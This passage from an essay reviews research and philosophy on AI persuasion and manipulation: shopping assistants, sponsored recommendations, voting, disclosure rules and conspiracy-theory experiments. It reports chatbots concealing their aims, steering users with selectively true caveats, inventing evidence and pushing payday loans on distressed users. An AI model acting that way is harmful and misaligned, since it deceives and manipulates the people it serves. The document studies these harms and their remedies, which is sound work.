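Quiz takers seem to have corrected their beliefs about the models during the quiz. On the first question, they followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders, but the gap shrank by about one point per question. Roughly three quarters of the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer.

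Liu and colleagues also looked at people who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it. Afterwards, these people followed Claude 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. Resisting a human persuader made no difference, which suggests that people were learning something about the model, rather than only that those who resisted Claude knew more and needed less advice.

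A shopper has fewer chances to learn this way because she seldom knows the right answer before she asks. But she can look things up, whereas Liu and colleagues banned web searches in their experiment. They also told Claude that it was fine to lie, so the experiment measures the damage from lies that people couldn't check. An assistant that only selected among true facts might do less damage, but it might also be harder to catch.

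### When sellers respond to AI shoppers

The proof of the no-harm result assumes that the buyer's options are fixed. That is reasonable for one shopper, but if millions of people shop with AI, sellers will change their prices and descriptions in response. Some shoppers may then end up worse off even though the AI is acting in their interest.

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a market with three products, of high, middle and low quality. Without AI, shoppers see only the two that the platform hosts. An AI assistant considers all three, shows each shopper the two that are best for her, and lets her choose. Shoppers know what they like, but they give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out in the comparison. Sellers anticipate all this when they set their prices.

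An accurate assistant can still leave a shopper worse off, as an example with invented prices shows. Suppose the platform used to show her only the best and the worst product. She bought the best one, worth $100 to her, for $60, a surplus of $40. The assistant now shows her the best product, reduced to $56, and the middle one, which is worth $82 to her and costs $44. The best product is still the better deal, with a surplus of $44. If the assistant persuades her to buy the middle one instead, her surplus is $38, which is $2 less than before.

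But the two products are now fairly similar in quality, so the $12 price difference stands out. If she counts it double, it outweighs the $18 difference in quality and she buys the middle product. Her surplus falls from $40 to $38, even though her best option became cheaper and the assistant showed it to her. Guo and colleagues call this an *alignment paradox*. In their model, some shoppers lose this way while shoppers as a whole gain.

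Prices may also rise. The assistant shows the middle product next to a better rival for some shoppers and a worse one for others, but the seller has to charge everyone the same price. Winning over shoppers who care little about quality would mean cutting the price for those who would pay more, so the seller may stop competing for shoppers who care little about quality. If the platform hosts the high- and middle-quality products, the assistant can therefore raise the prices of both. An AI agent that picks the product itself avoids the shopper's misjudged comparison, but it can also raise prices because it gives full weight to differences in quality that shoppers had underrated. A cheap rival then puts less pressure on the prices of better products.

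Sellers in this model compete for a place on the shortlist only through prices. Guo and colleagues note that real retailers already edit their websites to become more visible in AI recommendations.

A seller might also make its offer harder to compare. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) simulated a subscription market in which the buyer was a small language model, Qwen3-8B. Each of two sellers chose a markup and one of three ways of wording the same fees, from plain to convoluted. In one version, the model turned the contracts into sums for a calculator, and a program picked the better offer. In another, the model received verified total prices and picked the offer itself. Across all combinations of markups and wordings, the calculator version found the best offer 84% of the time and the verified-price version 69%.

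Ning then worked out which combinations the sellers would settle on if each maximised its profit. In the worst such equilibrium for customers, the verified-price version left them with a surplus of 53 units, while the calculator version left them with only 33, even though it was the more accurate buyer. Its remaining mistakes may have happened to be ones that sellers could profit from.

Accuracy is also an incomplete measure because it ignores the size of mistakes. Ning gives the example of a customer with three offers, worth 100, 99 and 0 to her. If an AI buyer picks the best offer 90% of the time and the worthless one 10% of the time, she gets 90 on average. If it picks the best offer only 80% of the time but the second best the other 20%, she gets 99.8.

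The reversal in the simulated market is only suggestive. When Ning repeated the whole calculation on resampled scenarios, the advantage of verified prices ranged from −13 to 34 units. The simulation also supplied the verified totals for free, and the estimated advantage would disappear if checking them cost customers 20 units per purchase.

### When other people have a vote

The no-harm guarantee for a single buyer doesn't extend to an electorate, because a voter who ignores a politician's message is still bound by a law that others pass in response to it. This is true even if every voter is rational and knows the politician's scheme. In *Persuading Voters*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) prove this for simple majority rule. When a majority would reject a proposal without further information, the study that best serves the politician never makes a majority strictly better off and may make a majority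 strictly worse off.

In their example where three voters each lose 0.3 on average, the proposal benefits one voter at the expense of the other two. But a majority can also lose when all the voters agree on which proposals should pass. Suppose Anna, Ben and Cara vote on a proposal that may be good, flawed or bad. They all want only a good proposal to pass, but they disagree about how harmful a flawed or bad one would be. The table gives each voter's payoff if the proposal passes. If it fails, each gets 0.

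| Proposal | Number out of 100 | Anna | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 40 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Flawed | 25 | −1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Bad | 35 | −5 | −3 | −0.4 |

Without a study, Anna and Ben vote no and the proposal fails. The politician, who wants it to pass whatever its quality, commissions a public study with three possible results:

- *"Not bad"* covers 25 good proposals and all 25 flawed ones. Anna is exactly indifferent, so she votes yes, as does Cara. Ben votes no.
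- *"Not flawed"* covers the other 15 good proposals and 5 bad ones. Now Ben is indifferent and votes yes with Cara, while Anna votes no.
- *"Bad"* covers the remaining 30 proposals, which all three reject.

The politician gets 70 of 100 proposals passed, although only 40 are good, by putting together a different majority each time. Over all 100 proposals, Anna loses 10 and Ben loses 25, while Cara gains 33. Anna and Ben lose only on proposals they voted against. Neither votes against their own interests, so researchers who checked whether the study had misled individual voters would find nothing wrong.

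Requiring a unanimous vote would help, because the politician would have to convince Anna and Ben at the same time. The best study for the politician would then recommend the 40 good proposals and 20 of the flawed ones.

| Voting rule and information | Proposals passed | Anna | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No study | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority rule, politician's best study | 70 | −10 | −25 | +33 |
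| Unanimity, politician's best study | 60 | +20 | 0 | +36 |
| Majority rule, full truth | 40 | +40 | +40 | +40 |

Even Cara, who benefits from the study under majority rule, does better under unanimity. Alonso and Câmara prove more generally that when voters rank the possible states in the same order and would agree if they knew the truth, every voter does at least as well under unanimity as under any weaker rule. If voters' interests differ more, unanimity may block proposals that most of them want. It is also more practical for a jury or a board than for a national electorate.

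Voters could instead promise to reject any proposal that comes without a complete study. But Alonso and Câmara point out that if the politician produced an informative but incomplete study that favoured the proposal, a majority would want to break the promise and vote yes. Unlike the politician, who can commit to a scheme, voters in this model have no way to commit to demanding a better one.

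## Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Someone who has lost nothing may still object to how an assistant persuaded her. Suppose the assistant in the shop keeps its scheme secret from buyers who trust it completely. It still recommends the product to everyone it suits and to 3 in 7 of those it doesn't. So 60 out of 100 buy and 70 make the right decision, the same as when the assistant announced its scheme. Yet many people would say that only the secret version wrongs the buyers. Whether they are right depends on what manipulation is and why it is bad.

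The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions into three families: bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. It treats hidden influence as a way of bypassing reason, but that view has its own defenders and leads to different verdicts. Six cases show where the accounts disagree:

- *Open scheme*: the assistant announces that it recommends the product to 3 in 7 of the people it doesn't suit.
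- *Secret scheme*: the assistant does the same without telling anyone.
- *One-sided caveats*: the assistant mentions real drawbacks of rival products but none of the sponsored product's.
- *Labelled recommendation*: the assistant promotes a product that carries a "Sponsored" label.
- *Flood of facts*: a chatbot makes 37 claims for one side of a political question in a quarter of an hour, most of them accurate.
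- *Healthy nudge*: an assistant with a secret instruction to promote healthy eating tells a user how many calories a burger contains. She orders a salad and is later glad she did.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Subliminal advertising is the clearest example of influence that bypasses reason. It probably doesn't work as people imagine, but if a message too brief to notice could make someone buy a drink, most people would call that manipulation. However, if manipulation has to bypass reason this completely, a guilt trip doesn't count, because the target feels guilty and then decides what to do. None of the six cases would count either. A looser definition could include every non-rational influence, but then frightening pictures on cigarette packets and smart clothes at a job interview would also count as manipulation.

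Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, proposes an intermediate definition, under which an influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. A common sign of manipulation is that the person later feels betrayed, with good reason. A buyer who found out about the secret scheme might well feel that way. But the definition sets no threshold for how much reflection is sufficient, so two people could accept it and still disagree about most of the six cases.

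The trickery account defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them (Noggle 1996, *Manipulative Actions*). The standard example is Iago, who tricks Othello into suspecting his wife. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation. Attention falls short if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice, so one-sided caveats can be a trick even when every caveat is true.

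The open scheme is harder to judge. The assistant leads 30 buyers whom the product doesn't suit to raise their estimate of the chance that it does from 0.3 to 0.5. This tricks them if a belief is faulty whenever it moves further from the truth, but not if a belief only has to fit the evidence, which supports exactly 0.5. Fitting the evidence seems the better standard, since even a good medical test gives some healthy people a worrying result. The scheme also makes beliefs more accurate across all 100 buyers, reducing their average squared error from 0.21 to 0.15. But unlike a medical test, the assistant misleads those 30 buyers deliberately, so anyone who thinks a persuader should never knowingly mislead people will object to the open scheme too.

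Nagging is the main counterexample to the trickery account, because a teenager who nags a parent for a phone deceives nobody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle now answers that a person who gives in to pressure also makes a mistake, by acting against her own better judgment.

If manipulation is a kind of pressure weaker than coercion, nagging clearly counts. So does a doctor making it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it to keep the doctor's goodwill, not because she is convinced it will help. But Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him, and most philosophers who discuss pressure regard it as only one form of manipulation. The account is also little help with selective information. Refusing has no bad consequences for the person in any of the six cases, unless she gives in to the flood of facts just to make it stop.

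Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. One of their examples is a leaked Facebook document that, according to a 2017 newspaper report, described how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt insecure. Facebook called the report misleading. An advertisement sent at such a moment may contain nothing false, and the teenager can see that it is an advertisement, but she can't see why it arrived just then.

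Guilt trips and nagging are also counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden, because they happen in the open. Susser and colleagues reply that these aren't manipulation. They argue that a target who can't resist has been coerced, and one who can resist but gives in has acted on a bad reason. This reply is consistent, but it excludes some of the most familiar examples of manipulation.

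Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too vague, since nobody knows everything that influences them. Susser and colleagues answer that an influence isn't hidden if people's ordinary assumptions about it are correct. A smoker who sees a frightening picture on a packet correctly guesses that health officials want her to quit. If the alcohol industry had bribed the officials to put it there, so that smokers would drink instead, her guess would be wrong and the influence would be hidden.

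A reader who sees a "Sponsored" label on a recommendation will probably assume that someone paid for the product's place on the list. If the payment also bought criticism of the other products, the label discloses only part of the influence.

| Case | Fails to engage reason (Sunstein) | Trickery | Hidden influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open scheme | No | No, if beliefs need only fit the evidence | No |
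| Secret scheme | Probably | Yes, if she trusts the assistant | Yes |
| One-sided caveats | Probably | Yes, if she takes silence as good news | Yes, unless she expects the bias |
| Labelled recommendation | Depends on what it says | Depends on what it says | Only if the label leaves out the bias |
| Flood of facts | Depends on how it persuades | Depends on how it persuades | Not the aim, but perhaps the method |
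| Healthy nudge | Probably not | No | Yes |

Whether a flood of facts is manipulative depends on why making more claims persuades people, which Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't determine from their data. If each claim adds a relevant reason, the chatbot is mostly arguing honestly. If people take a long list as a sign of a strong case, the chatbot is exploiting a habit that is no longer reliable. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that the chatbot could argue the other side at equal length. If those participants were much harder to persuade, the length of the list probably accounted for much of the effect.

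### Systems whose intentions are unclear

El-Sayed and colleagues wrote their definitions of rational persuasion and manipulation for generative AI, and neither requires intent or concealment. Rational persuasion is output likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output is also likely to change or reinforce these, but it does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

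They also distinguish between harm caused by the process of persuasion and harm caused by its outcome. Rational persuasion can turn out badly, as it does for the child with the allergy, but the process itself does no harm. Manipulation harms a person's autonomy, her ability to make her own decisions, even if she ends up better off.

Selective truths are hard to classify as either persuasion or manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking as a mechanism of persuasion and put it in a group with an intermediate risk of harm, below deception. They accept that speakers have to arrange information somehow, but object when the arrangement uses people's biases to distract them from what matters most. One-sided caveats would often meet that description. They would also count technical language that the listener can't follow as manipulation, even if the argument was sound. The same reasoning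 might apply to 37 claims that arrive faster than anyone can consider them. The healthy nudge is rational persuasion on these definitions, because the calorie count is true and relevant.

They admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. A fitness coach may cite solid evidence about exercise and shame a client about his body in the same session. A reviewer who reads a single reply also can't tell whether it came from the open or the secret scheme, because the two can produce exactly the same messages and differ only in whether the buyer knows the rule.

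Susser and colleagues think manipulation has to be intentional, which raises a separate problem. An algorithm might try many versions of a sales message, keep whichever sells best, and so arrive at a manipulative one that nobody chose. The search over prompts in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* worked much like this and produced letters that misrepresented weak students.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* defines intent by a pattern of behaviour rather than a mental state. A system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. Researchers can look for this by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the system adapts to keep its influence. Salvi and colleagues' bookshop study came close to such a test, because the software picked the sponsored book at random. The chatbot gave caveats mostly about books without a sponsor, so the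 caveats can't simply have reflected the books' quality. That chatbot had been told to persuade, but the same test would work on a system that had not.

Ignoring intent would be too strict. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system acting at random might covertly and harmfully influence someone once without any tendency to do it again. They also distinguish intent from incentive. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training, but it may never act on that incentive.

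Their treatment of secrecy is less convincing. They hold that someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she doesn't. This makes the open scheme persuasion, which seems right. But a reader might resent a sponsored recommendation and still be swayed by it. Nobody has coerced her, since she could have closed the window.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation as negligent influence, in which the manipulator doesn't care whether its method shows people good reasons for doing what it wants. Under this definition, a shop that deploys the prompt that sells the most without checking why it works would be manipulating its customers, whatever is going on inside the model. A practical advantage of this definition is that it directs the complaint at the shop, which can do something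 about the problem.

### How true statements can manipulate

The claim that an assistant can manipulate people without saying anything false rests on the following argument:

1. What a true statement tells a listener depends on how the speaker chose it.
2. If a sender chooses statements that serve its own aim, while the listener reasonably thinks it chooses those that matter most to her, she may draw conclusions that her evidence doesn't support.
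3. A sender can use this mistake to move her towards the option it prefers.
4. Moving someone by means of a mistake that one has encouraged and concealed is manipulation.
5. Therefore a sender can manipulate someone using only true statements.

The shopper with the five reviews illustrates the first three premises. The review she saw was genuine, but it could persuade her to buy only if she thought someone had picked it at random. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives a simpler example, in which someone tells a friend about recent plane crashes to stop her from boarding a flight. The crashes happened, but they are very weak evidence about how risky her flight is.

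The word "reasonably" in the second premise limits the argument. People who listen to a defence lawyer don't expect a balanced account, so they can allow for what she leaves out. Buyers who know about the open scheme can do the same. Someone who ignores a clear and complete warning is partly responsible for their mistake, but a single word such as "Sponsored" is rarely complete.

Philosophers are most likely to dispute the fourth premise, though it fits both the trickery and hidden-influence accounts. Sunstein starts from the opposite presumption, that an institution just providing facts is hard to accuse of manipulation. But he makes an exception for disclosures that draw attention to one aspect of a product and make it seem more important than it is. *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*, Sunstein's summary of his 2025 book on manipulation, also includes hiding crucial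 information as a form of manipulation.

A buyer who hears only about the rivals' faults has no particular reason to ask about the sponsored product's unless she knows that the assistant has a sponsor. If she does know, a critic has some grounds for saying that she is an adult and should ask. To ask, the shopper in Li's headphone example would have needed to notice that the assistant's question left out the quality she cared about most.

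### Does all advice manipulate?

Every adviser has to choose what to mention and what to put first. An assistant that mentioned everything it knew about headphones would be useless. If such choices are unavoidable, perhaps there is nothing wrong with making them deliberately.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to answer a similar defence of nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented. Jones is on a crowded subway train to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into other passengers. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just before it closes. This isn't excused just because some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, an assistant has to leave something out, but that doesn't entitle it to leave out whatever would lose it a sale.

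The story shows that the excuse fails, but not which selections are acceptable. One test is to imagine that the commission moves to a different product while the buyer's needs stay the same. An honest adviser would give the same answer, but an assistant that mentions caveats only for products without a commission would now apply them to the product that had just lost it.

A defence lawyer would fail this test too, since she would call different witnesses if the other side hired her. Selecting information is therefore manipulative only if it is chosen to serve the sender's aim and the listener has good reason to think it is chosen to meet the listener's own needs. An adviser who leaves out something important by mistake isn't manipulating anyone, although the buyer may lose just as much.

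This criterion gives less reason to call the healthy nudge manipulation than the hidden-influence account does. The assistant follows an aim that the user doesn't know about, but if she cares about her health, it also tells her something she needs. Susser and colleagues would still call it manipulation. In their example, friends know that a woman worries about her weight and secretly plan to put articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them. She decides not to drink and agrees that this is the better choice, but Susser and colleagues think her friends manipulated her because she did what they planned without knowing about the plan.

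It seems a minor wrong at most if the articles gave her a fair picture. It would be more serious if the salad had as many calories as the burger and the assistant didn't tell her. The assistant could avoid the problem by telling her about its instruction. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2*, argues that nudges are harder to object to when their aims are legitimate and they are fully transparent.

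### What if people stand by their choice?

Most participants in the bookshop experiment kept their choice after learning which books had a sponsor, but this doesn't establish that the chatbot had treated them fairly. Salvi and colleagues offered them only the book or a dollar, so a participant who kept her book showed that she valued it at more than a dollar or couldn't be bothered to change, not that she preferred it to the other four books. She also didn't learn what the chatbot had left out, so the one-sided descriptions could still have influenced her when she chose again.

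If a better experiment gave people all the facts and a free choice among the books, and they still kept the sponsored one, they would have lost nothing. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation would still have interfered with how those people decided. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better. People often care about making a choice themselves as well as getting a good result.

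The shop example gives a more concrete reason. The open and secret schemes lead to the same purchases when every buyer needs a belief of 0.5 to buy. But a cautious buyer who needs 0.8 would refuse under the open scheme, because a recommendation only justifies a belief of 0.5. Under the secret scheme, she trusts the recommendation and buys. Secrecy prevents her from applying her own standard. It also prevents a buyer who needs only 0.5 from doing so, although that buyer's purchases are the same under either scheme.

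The philosopher Massimo Renzo, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thinks manipulation is wrong because the manipulator exploits a person's ability to respond to reasons and makes it serve the manipulator's ends. The assistant's secret scheme fits this account. It works because buyers think about the recommendations and act on them sensibly, but start from a false assumption that the assistant has left uncorrected.

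Some philosophers think the wrong has another source. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation leaves people free to choose and is often harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some independent right. On Gibert's view, a buyer's complaint about the secret scheme would need to appeal to something like a right to honest advice from anyone who claims to advise her. That right seems plausible, so the practical conclusion may be much the same.

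A person's later approval is weak evidence that the influence was not wrong, because the influence may also have changed what the person approves of. Permission given in advance is better evidence. Someone who asks an assistant to talk her out of ordering burgers has agreed to one-sided arguments, and she can withdraw her agreement. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users beforehand how they want a system to influence them, and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed, but note that companies may have an interest in ignoring the answers.

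Even when manipulation wrongs someone, a stronger reason can outweigh that wrong. Few people would condemn an interrogator who tricks a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden, but earning a commission on headphones is a much weaker reason to manipulate someone.

### Citizens as well as customers

A shopper's purchase mainly affects the shopper, but a voter helps decide which laws bind everyone. People who never spoke to a chatbot can therefore have a complaint if it manipulated their fellow voters. They may also have a second complaint, whoever won, because citizens in a democracy are supposed to have equal standing when they try to change one another's minds. Someone who secretly controls which facts a popular assistant mentions has far more influence than other citizens, who don't know there is anything to argue against.

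A chatbot can manipulate people using only true statements. Suppose a campaign's chatbot tells tenants that a housing bill limits rents and tells landlords that it cuts their taxes. Both statements are accurate, but neither group hears what the other was told, and the bill's opponents don't see either conversation. Sunstein gives the more traditional example of a campaign advertisement that uses accurate quotations out of context to make an opponent look ridiculous and frightening. Unlike the bill's opponents, the target of that advertisement can see it and supply the context.

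According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Keith Dowding proposes that persuaders in democratic debate shouldn't appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. A campaign that lets a language model write thousands of different arguments can hardly meet this demanding standard, because nobody in the campaign has read most of them. It could come closer by giving the model a fixed set of arguments that the campaign is willing to defend in public.

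Unequal influence is much older than AI. Newspaper owners choose what to print, and rich candidates buy more advertising. Cheap chatbots might help poorer campaigns catch up. Unequal influence is therefore a weak objection to a campaign that openly discloses whom its chatbot works for. It is a much stronger objection to a company that secretly biases a general-purpose assistant, because users have good reason to expect neutral answers and political opponents can't buy the same access.

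Velez and colleagues' chatbot did something similar when it secretly argued about basic income for eight weeks, and it hardly changed anyone's mind. Susser and colleagues can criticise such attempts even when they fail. They say someone has been manipulated only if the influence affected her decision, but they call a strategy a manipulative *practice* if a reasonable person would expect it to manipulate people. They think political decisions need more protection from such practices than purchases do, because autonomy is more fundamental to politics and more depends on it there.

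## What protects consumers and citizens

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer chatbots in the EU to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system. This addresses the worry that people will mistake a machine for a human, but users who know they are talking to a chatbot may still not know what its operator wants them to do.

### Disclosing the aim

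Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared these two kinds of disclosure in the week before the duty took effect. They had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot, which they introduced as outreach from a campaign for the policy. They instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. One group saw no notice. A second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third saw the same label on a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

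Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no notice, by 13.1 with the label and by 6.3 with the quoted instructions. The label probably had no effect because people already knew what it disclosed. In each group, 98% to 99% knew they had talked to an AI, and 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

The people who saw the instructions argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also wrote slightly more messages than the group with no notice, so they weren't leaving early. This fits Tomaino's finding that people who argue back less are easier for a chatbot to persuade.

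People who saw no card could still have guessed which side the chatbot was on, because they knew it came from a campaign. So the card may have worked mainly by revealing the chatbot's method and the instruction to hide it. The experiment can't show which part of the card mattered, because everyone who saw the card saw all of it.

Some of the remaining 6.3 points may be drift, which can't be measured because no group had a neutral chat for comparison. Some of the shift may also be reasonable, because a fact can be a good reason to support a policy even if a campaign chose it. A listener who knows the facts were selected should give them less weight but not ignore them.

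In the bookshop experiment, a "Sponsored" label and a general warning had no clear effect on customers' choices. One possible reason is that the label reveals a payment but not what the chatbot does in return. Customers who knew that the chatbot mainly criticized unsponsored books would know which sentences to doubt. Another possible reason is that customers who distrust the sales talk still have to pick a book and may have little else to go on, whereas people who distrust a political argument can keep their existing opinion. Showing customers the chatbot's full instructions would help separate these explanations.

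Quoting the instructions has limits as a general remedy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think people may get used to such notices and pay them less attention. They also want disclosures to be binding and open to audit, because an operator could quote a harmless instruction and use another. If a model's persuasive habits come from its training, there may be no instruction to quote. In the running example, it would help the buyer more to know how often the assistant recommends the product to people it doesn't suit.

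Persuaders are unlikely to volunteer the instructions they give their chatbots. People who saw a campaign's instructions found its methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A health ministry that disclosed how it had instructed a chatbot to argue for vaccination might face the same reaction.

### Requiring the truth

A different approach is to restrict what the chatbot may say. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a model instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories as false.

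| Model | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with an accuracy instruction | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

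Truth had no consistent advantage when the models were free to lie, though it did produce more large changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when the model argued for it. But participants rated the model that argued for the theory as more informative and its arguments as stronger, and didn't find it any more biased.

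Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments made it about two thirds less effective at persuading people to believe conspiracy theories, and barely changed how well it argued against them. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to conversations where the model was told to promote a theory but didn't. This happened about 15% of the time, often because the model ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, but the paper's figures imply that they account for a little under half of the reduction. In the other conversations where it was told to promote a theory, the model's mostly true arguments still raised belief by nearly 8 points.

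One participant thought the government might be spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Standard GPT-4o raised this person's confidence from 49% to 99% with invented evidence. A model restricted to the truth could have pointed out that the US Army sprayed a chemical over St. Louis in the 1950s. Because that is true, a fact-checker who examines one sentence at a time would have no reason to object, even though it is almost no evidence about the trails behind today's airliners.

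In the theory's terms, banning false statements turns cheap talk into verifiable disclosure. That helps, but it protects listeners fully only if they assume that withheld information is unfavorable. Many people in Jin and colleagues' experiment weren't suspicious enough when information was withheld.

A ban on false statements would probably protect shoppers less than people who are unsure about a conspiracy theory. A model that has to be accurate soon runs out of evidence for a false theory, but it can still steer shoppers away from a rival product by citing real faults, which nearly every decent product has. The persuading chatbots in the bookshop study rarely contradicted the catalogue, and Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights, so the ban would have changed little in either study.

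A stricter rule would apply to the conclusion as well as to each sentence, and one model already behaves somewhat like this. When Costello and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to promote the theories and allowed it to invent evidence, it did so in only 21% of conversations and usually argued the other side, and belief in the theories fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a model that declines to make a misleading case, at least when the facts are well established. It is much harder to establish whether a particular novel suits a particular reader.

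Corrections also worked well. After the conversations that promoted a theory, a second chat rebutted the model's false claims, and belief in the theory fell below its starting level. But the correction came immediately and addressed specific falsehoods. Someone correcting a selectively true argument would have to identify what it left out.

People also seem more careful about what they share than about what they believe, which further protects citizens. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after their chat. Talking to a model that argued against the theory cut the share who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points. The three models that argued for it raised that share by 4 to 9 points, but none of these increases was statistically significant.

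### What users can do themselves

Users can also give the assistant instructions. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated Wu and colleagues' flight-booking test with ten open models, whose weights anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The operator's prompt included an instruction to favour sponsoring airlines. Each model had to choose between a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and another at $500 to $700 on a comparable schedule. Maier and colleagues tried adding one of four short requests to the user's message.

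| User's added request | Sponsored picks, open models | Sponsored picks, OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Put every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

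The last request almost eliminated the steering and worked far better than changing the operator's prompt. When Maier and colleagues rewrote that prompt so that GPT-4o would serve only the customer, sponsored picks fell from 45% to 26%.

However, the table doesn't explain the whole result, because the request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and a model that obeys will hardly ever choose one at twice the price. The same criterion without a table worked nearly as well. Such a criterion is harder to write for headphones, because the cheapest pair is often not the best. The models also had only two flights to list, whereas a shopping assistant decides which products and qualities go into the table. If it leaves out the quality on which the rival product is better, the table has the same flaw as the question in Li's headphone example.

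Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. In a separate test, the operator asked the models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest, and the user said they were in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday loan in all 200 conversations, and the open models did so in 958 out of 1,000. Maier and colleagues argue that people in distress are in no position to compare offers, so safety training is the only remedy. They didn't try the added requests in this test, so nobody knows whether a table would have helped. But even a neutral table of payday lenders would only help the user find the cheapest payday loan, when they might do better to borrow elsewhere or not at all.

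Such a request also protects only the people who think to make it, and fewer than a quarter of readers in the bookshop's persuasion group reported any bias. Maier and colleagues suggest teaching the habit in schools, which would be far cheaper than retraining every commercial assistant. Operators could respond by telling their models to refuse such requests, though a refusal might itself make users wary.

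Sharing less personal information may also help. In another test by Maier and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight 10% to 15% of the time to users with $500 and about 90% of the time to users with $200,000. The size of the site's commission made almost no difference. Richer travellers may care less about price, but the sponsored flight cost more and offered them no obvious advantage. Users who don't mention how much money they have may be less likely to be recommended the sponsored flight, although the researchers didn't test this.

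### Several advisers instead of one

In the running example, a single independent review removed most of the assistant's influence on sales. Another AI system could provide a second opinion, but it might have an aim of its own. In *Competition in Persuasion* (2016), Gentzkow and Kamenica studied several senders who choose their signalling schemes at the same time. Each sender can add information but cannot take back what another has revealed. An outcome is therefore stable only if no sender would gain by revealing more.

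Suppose the shop's assistant uses its best scheme, so that 60 buyers think the product has a 0.5 chance of suiting them and 40 know that it doesn't suit them. A second adviser works for a competitor and gains whenever a buyer walks away. Of the 60, it warns all 30 whom the product doesn't suit and 29 of the 30 whom it does. A buyer who hears this warning puts the chance that the product suits her at 29/59, or about 0.49, and doesn't buy, so sales drop from 60 to 1.

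The first assistant would then do better to reveal more itself. If a buyer is unsure, the first assistant can gain by telling her more when her belief is below 0.5, and the second can when it is 0.5 or above. The process stops only when every buyer knows the truth. Buyers then make the right decision 100 times out of 100 instead of 70, even though helping them is neither assistant's goal.

If both advisers earn a commission on the same product, neither gains by revealing more than the original scheme does. Sales can then stay at 60, in which case the second opinion doesn't help the consumer.

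Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, extend this reasoning to conversations with several AI systems whose aims partly overlap with the user's. Their condition is that some weighted average of the systems' payoffs, plus a constant, comes within ε of the user's own payoff in every situation:

|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, ω) + *c* − *u*(*a*, ω)| ≤ ε

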